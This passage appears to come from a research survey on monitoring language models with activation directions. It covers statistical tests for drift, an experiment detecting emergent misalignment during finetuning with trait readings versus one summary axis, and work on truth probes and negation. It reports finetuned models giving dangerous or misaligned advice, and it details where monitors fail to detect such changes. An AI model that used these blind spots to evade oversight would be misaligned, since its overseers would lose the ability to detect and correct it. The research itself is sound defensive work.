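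The choice between the sum of squares and the largest reading matters more or less depending on the number of readings. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) consider a shift in just one of p independent readings. To detect it reliably, the sum of squares needs a shift of at least about p^(1/4), while the largest reading needs one of about √(2 log p) (natural log). For 50 readings these are 2.7 and 2.8, so the formulas, which ignore constant factors, suggest no real difference, although the table shows that the largest reading already does better. For 10,000 readings they are 10 and 4.3. Summing squares therefore loses much more sensitivity to a change in a single direction when a monitor has a very large number of directions.

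Arias-Castro and colleagues also show that when the signs of the shifts are unknown and more than about √p of the p readings shift, no method does substantially better than the sum of squares. When fewer than about p^(1/4) shift, no method does substantially better than the largest reading. For 50 traits, these thresholds are about seven and three. The proofs hold in the limit as the number of readings grows, so the thresholds are only a guide for 50.

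In between, the best evidence may be an unusual number of moderately large readings, rather than the total or the single largest reading. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, develop a test for this from an idea of John Tukey's. Suppose 8 of 50 traits pass the ordinary 1.96 threshold and none passes 3.29. Chance alone would give 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.54, so the count is (8 − 2.5)/1.54, or about 3.6, standard deviations above average. Tukey suggested treating values of about 2 or more as significant. Donoho and Jin repeat the calculation at many thresholds and take the largest result, with a stricter cutoff to account for the repetition. They prove that, with enough independent readings, this test detects sparse changes wherever any test could, and that it doesn't require knowing how many readings moved or by how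 much.

None of these tests uses information about the direction of the change. *Efficiency of change point tests in high dimensional settings* (2014) concludes that when researchers know the likely direction, projecting onto it is always preferable to summing over all the readings, even if they have misjudged how the noise is correlated. The sum works well when the readings are independent and little or nothing is known about the direction. When the readings depend on each other, the sum can perform about as badly as a projection onto a random direction.

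A developer who doesn't know which pattern to expect can run two tests and allot half of the permitted false alarms to each. Doing this with the axis and the largest reading raises their thresholds to 2.24 and 3.48, respectively, but loses little detection of the changes that suit either test. The pair detects the single shift of 3.5 about 54% of the time, compared with 60% for the largest reading alone, and the shift of 0.6 in every trait about 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the axis alone. It detects the ten mixed shifts of 1.8 only about 41% of the time, compared with 84% for the sum of squares.

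*Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) combines a sum-type test with a maximum test. The two become independent as the number of readings grows, which makes them easier to combine accurately. Yan, Zhuang and Feng (2026), in *Analytically Calibrated Upper L-Statistics for High-Dimensional Mean Change-Point Testing*, add up only the k largest squared readings. With 50 traits, k = 1 would give the largest squared reading and k = 50 the sum of all of them. They compute one version with a small fixed k and another with k set to a fixed proportion of the readings, then combine the two results.

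Yan and colleagues' method also does not require knowing when a change began, which matters when monitoring a series of checkpoints. It compares the average before and after every possible split in the series, and its threshold accounts for the added chance of a false alarm from testing many splits.

Checkpoints can also help to detect small but lasting changes. An ordinary T² chart uses only the latest sample, which makes it insensitive to small shifts. Engineers developed cumulative charts to detect these shifts by combining evidence from successive samples. For example, if a shift of one standard error persists over 16 independent checks, their average has a standard error one quarter as large, so the shift becomes a 4-standard-error result. The gain would be smaller for successive checkpoints of one training run, because they share prompts and much of their training. Chen, Wang and Samworth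 (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, give a method of this kind for many streams of data at once. It guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, and its guaranteed speed of detection depends on how many streams the change affects.

### Conditions for detection

A useful standard is that a monitor should detect a change at least 80% of the time. For one reading with a threshold of 1.96, the true shift must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Kaplan defines the smallest drift that a test can reliably detect in the same way. The conditions for the 50-trait example are as follows.

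| Monitor | Condition for 80% detection |
|---|---|
| Fixed axis u | The shift along u is at least 2.8 |
| Largest of 50 readings | At least one trait shifts by about 4.1 or more |
| Sum of 50 squares | The trait shifts, squared and added, come to at least 30, a total length of about 5.5 |

The conditions for the axis and the sum of squares are necessary and sufficient, up to rounding. The condition for the largest reading is sufficient but not necessary, because several smaller shifts give that reading several chances to pass.

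An axis that points exactly along the shift can therefore detect a change about half the size of the smallest one the sum of squares can detect. The sum of squares would need nearly four times as many prompts to match it. The axis remains more sensitive as long as it lies within about 59 degrees of the shift, the angle whose cosine is 2.8/5.5, or 0.51. An axis 45 degrees off still registers 71% of the shift. A one-trait change lies 82 degrees from the equal-weight axis, which is why that axis detects it so poorly.

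Under the same conditions, the best monitor depends on how many traits move together. Suppose that some of the 50 traits shift by equal amounts in the direction that the axis counts as positive, and the others do not move. The largest reading detects the smallest shifts when one to three traits move, the sum of squares when about four to twelve do, and the equal-weight axis when more than about twelve do. If the traits move in different directions, the axis loses this advantage, and the sum of squares is the most sensitive whenever more than three traits move.

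### Changes outside the span of the directions

Each of these monitors can detect only the part of a change that lies within the span of its directions, the subspace made up of all their weighted sums. Fifty orthogonal directions in a 4,096-dimensional activation space leave 4,046 dimensions in which the mean activation can move without affecting any of the 50 readings or any statistic computed from them. A shift in a random direction would have only about 1% of its squared length inside the span. Training doesn't move activations at random, so well-chosen traits should capture much more of a shift than that, but no fixed list of traits can rule out a change it doesn't cover. Kaplan points out that behavioural tests similarly cannot detect drift in a disposition that none of their questions cover.

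Process engineers deal with this problem by also monitoring the remainder, which they get by subtracting from each measurement the part that their chosen directions account for. They then add up the squares of the remainder's components. For example, the activation (2, 1, 2) has a projection of 2 onto the honesty direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose squares add up to 5. The activation (2, 1, 50) has the same projection, but the squares of its remainder add up to 2,501.

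*Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using this residual statistic together with T², because T² covers only variation that the process model already includes. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) treats a high residual as a sign of a new kind of event that breaks the usual relationships between measurements. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) counts a process as fault-free only if both statistics stay below their limits.

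For a language model, the residual would be an insensitive test because summing squares over 4,046 dimensions accumulates a lot of noise. Even with independent noise of equal size in every dimension, a change outside the span would need a length of about 15 standard errors to give 80% detection, compared with 5.5 for the 50 trait readings. The residual also doesn't identify what changed, so a large one after finetuning could mean only that the model has learned a new format.

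## Seven trait directions against one axis in detecting emergent misalignment

Finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, may start to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues used it for the most direct comparison so far of the two kinds of monitor. Their seven trait readings missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while a single summary axis missed 18.9%. Honesty alone, one of the seven traits, missed only 2.8%, so the number of directions may explain little of the gap.

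### The experiment

Nghiem and colleagues finetuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They finetuned each model on each of seven datasets three times, with different random seeds. Every run used 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints, ten training steps apart.

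The researchers measured each checkpoint in two ways. For the internal measurement, they divided the drift along each of the seven trait directions over the 115 neutral prompts by the length of the original mean activation, because typical lengths differ by a factor of about 80 between the models. For the behavioural measurement, the model answered 72 open questions, such as what it would ask for if it were granted a single wish. GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which means at least five answers if all 72 are usable.

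The researchers used four of the datasets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture with some compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary school mathematics. For each model, they fitted a regressor, a formula that predicts the misalignment rate from the trait readings. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate is above 6%. They used the other three datasets for testing: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation in medicine, law and security, and number sequences with sinister associations. These three gave 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

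That test is fairly narrow. Its 468 checkpoints come from only 36 runs, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run are very similar. All 12 runs that stayed safe throughout used the number sequences, which were supposed to cause misalignment but didn't in these models. Both of the dangerous test datasets consist of bad advice, which the calibration data also included.

### One dominant direction of drift

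To build the summary axis, the researchers ran a principal component analysis on the final drift of the 48 calibration runs, using seven numbers for each run. The first principal component (PC1) explained 78.6% of the variance. Its largest weights are 0.60 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness, followed by −0.31 each for power-seeking and confidence, and 0.30 for honesty. Finetuning moved the models towards the negative end, which mostly means less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking.

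The axis changes little with the choice of datasets. When the researchers left out any one calibration dataset and recomputed the axis, the new PC1 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 with the original. Adding the test datasets gave a similarity of 0.992. The axis varies more between models. The similarity between each model's own PC1 and the pooled one is 0.96 for Gemma, 0.91 for Llama, 0.86 for Mistral and 0.81 for Qwen.

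The trait directions overlap, so their readings move together, which raises PC1's share even if the drift itself has no preferred direction. The average absolute cosine similarity between two directions ranges from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma, and the highest for any pair is 0.66. Seven equally variable and uncorrelated readings would give each component a share of about 14%, but that is too low a baseline for judging PC1's 78.6%. Nghiem and colleagues ran three controls for this overlap.

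| Models | PC1 share of trait drift | Random drift, 95th percentile | After whitening | PC1 share in full activation space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 84.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% | 50.2% |
| Mistral | 94.4% | 66.5% | 90.3% | 36.9% |
| Qwen | 91.9% | 64.0% | 89.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma | 99.6% | 78.0% | 98.3% | 77.9% |
| All four | 78.6% | 54.5% | 56.9% | not applicable |

The random-drift control is the most informative about the headline figure. The researchers replaced each run's drift with a vector of the same length in a random direction, projected it onto the same seven trait directions, and recomputed PC1, repeating this 1,000 times. In the individual models, the 95th percentile of PC1's share was between 64% and 78%, even though the random drift had no structure. The shares are this high partly because the trait directions overlap, and partly because each model has only 12 drift vectors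 and a few long ones can dominate the variance. The pooled share of 78.6% should therefore be compared with the pooled random benchmark of 54.5%, not with 14%. It exceeds that benchmark by 24 points, and every individual model exceeds its own by 16.5 to 27.9 points.

Whitening, which rescales the readings to remove the effect of overlap, lowers the pooled share from 78.6% to 56.9%. It hardly changes the share in Mistral, Qwen or Gemma but lowers Llama's by 17 percentage points. The researchers give no random benchmark for the whitened shares, so they are harder to judge.

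The last control applies principal component analysis to the drift in the full activation space, without using the trait directions. PC1 explains 37% to 78% of the variance, against a 95th percentile of 13% to 24% for random drift, so the models do share a direction of drift across datasets. The first five components together explain at least 96.9%. However, the trait readings make the drift look more one-dimensional than it is. In Mistral, PC1 explains 94% of the variance in the trait readings but only 37% in the activations.

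The main direction in which training moves a model is not necessarily a direction of misalignment. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics and training on harmful medical advice moved the models in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the negative end of the axis. The two kinds of training differed only in how far they moved the models. In Mistral and Qwen, they differed in distance too, but harmless training also followed the axis less closely than harmful training did.

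Kaplan applied the same published code to Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B and found more evidence that the readings respond to finetuning in general. Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading, even though its answers about self-interest did not become less aligned. Making the advice harmful added a further shift only about half as large. The traits also moved largely together as the share of harmful advice rose. When half the advice was harmful, power-seeking, honesty, corrigibility and confidence shifted 35% to 49% as far as they did when all of it was harmful. Harmlessness shifted 81% as far, but its percentages are the noisiest because its full shift was the smallest.

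### Detection results

Nghiem and colleagues tried three regressors. Ridge regression predicts the misalignment rate as a weighted sum of the readings. A random forest averages many decision trees that sort checkpoints by a series of cut-offs, such as whether honesty has fallen by more than a certain amount. Gradient boosting also uses trees but adds them one at a time to correct the remaining errors.

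The table gives the results on the 468 test checkpoints. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher predicted rate than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the alarm threshold. "|PC1|" is the distance moved along the summary axis, ignoring the sign.

| Input | Regressor | False negative rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
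|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven traits | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| \|PC1\| | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| \|PC1\| | Gradient boosting | 19.8% | 3.2% | 0.902 |
| \|PC1\| | Ridge | 19.4% | 21.1% | 0.913 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
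| Length of activation drift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven principal components of activations | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Seven principal components of activations | Random forest | 58.5% | 0.0% | 0.941 |
| 256 SAE features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| 256 SAE features | Random forest | 40.1% | 2.0% | 0.963 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

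With a random forest, the seven traits missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and |PC1| missed 41. The 95% intervals, which treat whole runs as the unit, are 0.4% to 3.6% for the seven traits and 7.8% to 32.1% for |PC1|. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which runs the researchers sampled.

Most of this difference, however, comes from one model, Llama, which accounts for 35 of the 41 checkpoints that |PC1| missed. On the other three models combined, |PC1| missed 6 checkpoints and the seven traits missed 4, although |PC1| also raised 10 false alarms, compared with 2 for the traits.

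The size of the gap also depends on details of the analysis. In an earlier version of the paper, with a danger threshold of 5%, the |PC1| forest missed 4.9% of dangerous checkpoints, against 2.2% for the seven traits. In the later version, the seven-trait miss rate changed little, but the |PC1| miss rate almost quadrupled. With ridge regression, the |PC1| miss rate was about the same in both versions, at 18.4% in the earlier one and 19.4% in the later one.

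The seven-trait monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous. It is therefore useful mainly for deciding when to run a more resource-intensive behavioural test, which is how Nghiem and colleagues recommend using it.

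The labels are more reliable than a test of 72 questions might suggest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same answers, it gave the 36 final checkpoints the same dangerous-or-not labels as GPT-4o. Results from a separate set of 140 prompts, with its own grading rules, matched the monitor's alarms 96.4% of the time.

### Equal scores and matched training data

The two runs mentioned earlier were both Llama runs, and both ended with |PC1| near 0.49, where 1 is the length of the original mean activation. The run trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, while the run trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%. Their seven trait readings differ, so a monitor that uses all seven can treat them differently. But the insecure-code run was part of the calibration data, so the pair shows how the axis can fail without adding independent evidence that the seven-trait profile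 succeeds.

A better test holds the subject of the training data constant. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. They had GPT-4o answer the same prompts with stories that take safety seriously, and finetuned each model three times on each version.

| Model | Misaligned answers, reckless stories | Misaligned answers, safe stories | Drift length, reckless | Drift length, safe |
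|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 22.2% | 0.0% | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mistral | 26.4% | 0.0% | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Qwen | 7.4% | 0.5% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Gemma | 21.7% | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The safe stories moved Llama's trait profile further than the reckless stories moved any of the other three models, so a developer could not use one drift limit for all four. Without any refitting, the seven-trait forest flagged 10 of the 12 reckless runs and none of the 12 safe ones at the final checkpoint. The two reckless runs it missed were both Qwen runs, and one of them had a misalignment rate of only 5.6%. Over all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

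This is good evidence that the seven readings respond to harmful content and not only to the amount of training. It is weaker evidence against using a single number, because the researchers report no |PC1| result for these runs. In every model, the reckless stories also produced longer drift than the safe ones, with no overlap between the intervals, so a per-model limit on drift length would have distinguished the two versions at the final checkpoint.

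### How many directions the monitor needs

The seven traits and |PC1| differ in more than the number of directions. PCA fits the weights in PC1 to capture the largest variation in drift, without information about which runs were dangerous. It fits one set of weights to four models whose own leading directions differ. |PC1| also discards the sign, so a run that makes a model more harmless and helpful gets the same score as one that makes it less so by the same amount. The grid of results doesn't include a signed version.

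A fairer way to test whether the number of traits matters is to remove traits and leave everything else unchanged. Nghiem and colleagues started with all seven traits and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal best preserved accuracy on the calibration data. They then fitted a new random forest with the remaining traits and ran it on the test checkpoints.

| Traits kept | False negative rate | Similarity of PC1 to the seven-trait PC1 |
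|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.84% | 1.00 |
| Six | 3.23% | 0.95 |
| Five | 1.84% | 0.93 |
| Honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility | 1.84% | 0.77 |
| Honesty, harmlessness, corrigibility | 1.84% | 0.70 |
| Honesty, corrigibility | 1.84% | 0.37 |
| Honesty | 2.76% | 0.30 |

Honesty alone missed 6 dangerous checkpoints, two more than all seven traits together. The researchers used only calibration data to decide which traits to drop, so they didn't pick honesty because it did well on the test. They don't report a false positive rate for honesty alone, which matters because the "evil" vector with ridge regression also missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The set of honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility had 4 misses and 5 false alarms, the same as the full set.

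The right-hand column shows that the direction that explains most of the drift can be quite different from the one that best detects danger. The honesty reading alone retains hardly any of the original PC1, but detection is nearly as good.

The honesty direction may have done so well because both dangerous test datasets consist of misleading or reckless advice. *Emergent Misalignment*, which tracked behaviour at every checkpoint while finetuning Qwen 2.5 7B, suggests that this direction would do less well on other kinds of data. Made-up facts increased about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour did on medical data, but on mathematics data they increased and malicious behaviour never followed. If an honesty reading tracks made-up facts, it would give an early warning in the medical case and a false alarm in the mathematical one. A separate reading for malice could distinguish the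 two cases.

### Which directions it needs

The choice of traits mattered much more than their number. The three-trait set of harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking had the best worst-case performance in calibration, but on the test data it missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. Replacing power-seeking with honesty cut the misses to 7.

This may also explain why |PC1| did so badly on Llama. Harmlessness and helpfulness make up 63% of the squared weights in PC1, and honesty only 9%. If the honesty reading separated dangerous from safe Llama checkpoints, PC1 mostly lost that signal by averaging it with the other traits, which is the dilution problem described earlier.

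Nghiem and colleagues ranked the traits in each model by how much calibration AUROC fell when they removed each one. Honesty came first in Mistral but sixth of seven in both Llama and Qwen. Across these three models, the median rank correlation between the lists was 0.04, or almost no agreement, and the best sets of three traits had no trait in common. Gemma's AUROC was too near the maximum to rank its traits. A trait with a low rank can still be informative. Even if honesty would work well alone, removing it may do little harm because overlapping traits carry much of the same information.

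Directions unrelated to alignment worked far worse. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers built seven directions for concepts such as formality, humour and verbosity, and also drew sets of seven random directions. With random forests, the concept directions missed 32.7% of dangerous checkpoints and the random directions missed 37.4%, compared with 2.2% for the alignment traits. Using seven directions is therefore not enough by itself. The random directions still caught more than 60% of dangerous checkpoints, probably because dangerous runs tend to move further and some of that movement shows up in almost any direction.

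A single well-chosen direction from another method can also work well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after finetuning. They found a "toxic persona" feature that controls emergent misalignment more strongly than any other they identified and can predict whether a model will show it.

That result also suggests caution in judging SAEs in general by the poor SAE scores in the table. The SAE there had only 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, and took a few seconds to train on a small sample. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) also used an SAE to filter the change in a model's activations after finetuning, and got an AUROC of 1.000 when just 1% of the training examples were harmful, with no false positives on harmless finetuning. Its score is not directly comparable to those in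 the table, because it detects contaminated training data rather than misaligned answers.

Even with the right traits, the choice and wording of the extraction prompts affect how many dangerous checkpoints the monitor misses. When Nghiem and colleagues used random subsets of three prompts per side instead of all five, the monitor missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints on average and 7.4% in the worst case. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all the prompts, the new trait directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the old ones, and the new PC1 had a similarity of 0.96 with the old PC1. The paraphrased directions still ranked the checkpoints well, with AUROC falling only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the monitor missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints at the original 6% threshold. Choosing a new threshold reduced this to 4.6%.

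### The regressor and the threshold

The seven traits lose much of their advantage with ridge regression. They miss 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 19.4% for |PC1|, and both flag 21.1% of the safe ones. A ridge prediction is a weighted sum, so it is in effect a summary axis. Even with its weights fitted to the misalignment rates in the calibration data, this axis did poorly here.

The trouble seems to come at least partly from converting a reading into a predicted rate. In the extreme-sports test, the ridge monitor for Mistral had an AUROC of 1.000, meaning it gave every dangerous checkpoint a higher score than every safe one. Yet it flagged all 45 safe checkpoints because its predictions were consistently too high. The axis had separated the two groups, so a higher threshold would have fixed the monitor.

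Several of the baselines have the opposite error. With gradient boosting, the 256 SAE features had an AUROC of 0.975, close to the seven traits' 0.989, but missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints because the predicted rates were too low. The seven principal components with a random forest had an AUROC of 0.941 and missed 58.5%. Comparing false negative rates at a single fixed threshold therefore makes some of these inputs look much less informative than they are.

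Flexible models don't always do better with more traits, either. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict directly whether a checkpoint was dangerous, and tested them by leaving out one calibration dataset at a time. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous checkpoints flagged and the share of safe ones passed. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, scored 82.3% with |PC1| and 76.9% with the seven traits. Random forests scored 74.4% with |PC1| and 74.7% with the seven traits. When a new dataset differs a lot from the calibration data, extra readings give a classifier more chances to learn patterns that don't carry over.

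### Labelled calibration data

The monitor also needs to be calibrated on dangerous checkpoints from the model it monitors. A random forest predicts by averaging misalignment rates from its calibration data, so it cannot predict a rate higher than the highest one in that data.

Nghiem and colleagues regrouped their datasets and removed every kind of bad advice from calibration. The seven-trait forest still missed only 7.6% of the 316 dangerous advice checkpoints. They then removed the extreme-sports data as well, which left 65 dangerous calibration checkpoints for Mistral, three for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma. The monitor missed only 1.9% of Mistral's dangerous checkpoints but all of those from the other three models, or 68.0% overall. Both tests used the same trait directions and type of regressor. Removing a dataset changes more than the number of dangerous examples, but it had a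 far larger effect than dropping six of the seven traits.

The forest failed similarly when the researchers left bad medical advice out of the original calibration data and tested on it. It missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. Nine of Mistral's checkpoints trained on school mathematics, which looks harmless, also crossed the 6% threshold, and a forest calibrated on the other datasets missed all nine.

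### Changes in training method

A monitor calibrated on one kind of training may not work as well on another. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, the seven-trait monitors missed 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints with gradient boosting and 21.7% with a random forest, while the |PC1| monitors missed 33.8% and 34.8%. Within ten steps, full finetuning moves a model almost as far along the axis as it will ever go, while LoRA takes about 60 steps, so a given distance no longer indicates how misaligned the model has become.

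Here too, much of the error came from the threshold. The researchers used the test labels, which a developer would not have, to find the lowest threshold that kept false positives to 5%. The random forest with seven traits then missed 8.9%. With ridge regression, the seven traits missed 8.1% and |PC1| missed 9.7%, so the single axis was nearly as good once both had thresholds set this way.

On longer training runs, the single axis did better than all seven traits. A monitor using only |PC1| flagged about 69% of checkpoints from harmless instruction training on 5,000 examples, because even harmless drift builds up over time. The researchers therefore added the training step and the average drift per step as inputs, and included a long harmless run in the calibration data. With logistic regression, this monitor caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on risky financial advice. On the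 harmless runs, it raised no false alarms in three models and flagged 2.8% of checkpoints in Gemma. A monitor using the seven traits and the training step flagged 95.0% of the harmless checkpoints in Llama, 46.7% in Qwen and 33.3% in Gemma. The single-axis monitor was sensitive to its alarm threshold. Raising the threshold from a 50% to a 60% probability of danger made it miss 26.4% of dangerous Llama checkpoints, and lowering it to 40% made it flag 25.0% of harmless Qwen checkpoints.

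Larger models gave mixed results. Forests calibrated on the four original models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4 14B but none in Qwen 2.5 14B. When the researchers calibrated the Qwen monitor on that model's own runs, it missed 16.4% of the dangerous checkpoints.

The monitor failed when finetuning began from a model that was already misaligned. The researchers took a copy of Mistral trained on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, and trained it further. The original seven-trait monitor never raised an alarm. They then extracted new trait directions from the misaligned copy and recalibrated, but the new monitor flagged every checkpoint when the threshold between safe and dangerous was 15% or lower. It was useful only for telling bad checkpoints from worse ones. At a threshold of 22%, it missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the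 rest.

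## How truth, refusal and misalignment went from one direction to several

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor still caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints when they cut it from seven traits to honesty alone, but this does not show that a model represents misalignment along only one direction. "One direction" can mean three different things in this research, and each takes a different kind of experiment to test.

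A direction controls a behaviour if steering along it makes the behaviour more or less common. It detects the behaviour if its reading separates cases with the behaviour from cases without it, including cases unlike those researchers used to find the direction. It is the only representation of the behaviour if no other direction controls or detects that behaviour, which researchers can test only by looking for others. A monitor needs a direction that detects the behaviour, but whether other representations exist affects how far to trust a normal reading, because a model with a second representation could change its behaviour without changing the reading along the first.

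Truth, refusal and emergent misalignment each have a well-known single direction, and in each case other work has found more.

### Truth and negated statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and recorded the activations at the end of each statement. In the larger models, true and false statements formed clearly separate groups. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish translations. This is good evidence that one direction can separate true from false simple statements on more than one topic.

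Marks and Tegmark also found that directions that detect truth about equally well can differ a lot in how well they control the model's answers. They shifted the activations along each direction and asked the model whether a statement was true. On their scale, 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference of means scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for making true statements seem false. A direction from logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate.

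A direction can also control a model's answers without detecting truth reliably. Marks and Tegmark built one from text that made no factual claims, by contrasting likely endings with unlikely ones. It scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same steering test, but as a truth probe it did worse than chance on some datasets. It may have worked for steering because true statements are often likely ones. But a likely ending can also make a statement false, as "France" does after "The city of Paris is not in".

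Negation causes trouble for truth probes too. As Bürger and colleagues note, Levinstein and Herrmann had shown in 2023 that classifiers trained on true and false statements may fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure with two directions. A general truth direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-sensitive direction separates them one way in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones. In symbols,

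activation = average activation + t × general direction + t × p × polarity-sensitive direction

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The average is taken separately over affirmative and negated statements.

Suppose the general direction is (1, 0), the polarity-sensitive direction is (0, 2), and both averages are zero. The second is longer here because it has a larger effect on the activation. A researcher who trains only on affirmative statements takes the difference between the first two rows of this table, (2, 4), and scales it to length 1, which gives about (0.45, 0.89). The last column shows the readings on that direction.

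| Statement | True? | Activation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | (−1, −2) | −2.24 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | (1, −2) | −1.34 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 1.34 |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and misclassifies both negated ones. The second coordinate is positive whenever Paris appears with France, with or without "not", so it tracks whether the city and country match. In affirmative statements, matching is the same as being true, so the probe cannot distinguish the two.

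Training on both affirmative and negated statements solves this problem. The difference between true and false is (2, 4) for the affirmative statements and (2, −4) for the negated ones. Adding the two gives (4, 0), which points along the general direction, and subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 8), which points along the polarity-sensitive one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this calculation to find both directions in a small Qwen model.

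The second direction explains why the old probes failed, but a monitor may not need to track it. *Social Priors* used the same model of activations to find a general truth direction in Qwen 3 32B, from four sets of 354 statements. That direction alone perfectly separated true from false among affirmative statements and among negated ones. Bürger and colleagues' lie detector combines a truth reading with a reading of whether the statement is affirmative or negated. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its last step as a weighted sum of the two readings, which amounts to projecting onto a single direction. The detector reached 93.8% accuracy on 52 scenarios that included lies the model wrote. An earlier summary of *Truth is Universal* gave 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

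*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports an AUROC of 0.938 for a single truth axis and 0.989 for a full linear probe. A linear probe also projects onto one direction, so the gap shows that a better single direction exists, not that detection needs several.

### Layers, training and harder statements

In the worked example, the probe inverts on negated statements because the polarity-sensitive part of the activation is larger than the general part. The probe would read zero on every negated statement if the two parts were equal, and would classify them correctly if the general part were larger. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found a similar progression through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated ones, their AUROC was close to 0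 between layers 4 and 10, so they ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair.

At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones too. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing. A developer who tested a layer 7 probe only on affirmative statements would see excellent results and would not find out that it fails on negated ones.

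Training can also change the sign of a probe's result. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes on simple statements and applied them to negated ones, measuring the gap between true and false in standard deviations. In the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the gaps were −1.28 and −1.43, meaning the probes scored false statements higher than true ones. After supervised finetuning, the gaps were +0.69 and +3.05. The base models did represent the truth of the negated statements, since other probes decoded it perfectly, but the direction learned from simple statements was the wrong one for reading it.

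Truth probes can also fail for reasons other than negation. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. Its AUROC was 0.57 on lists of five cities, little better than guessing, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes for simple facts also depended on the prompt. Those trained with a prompt asking whether the statement was correct were almost orthogonal to those trained on the statements alone.

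### Different kinds of lies

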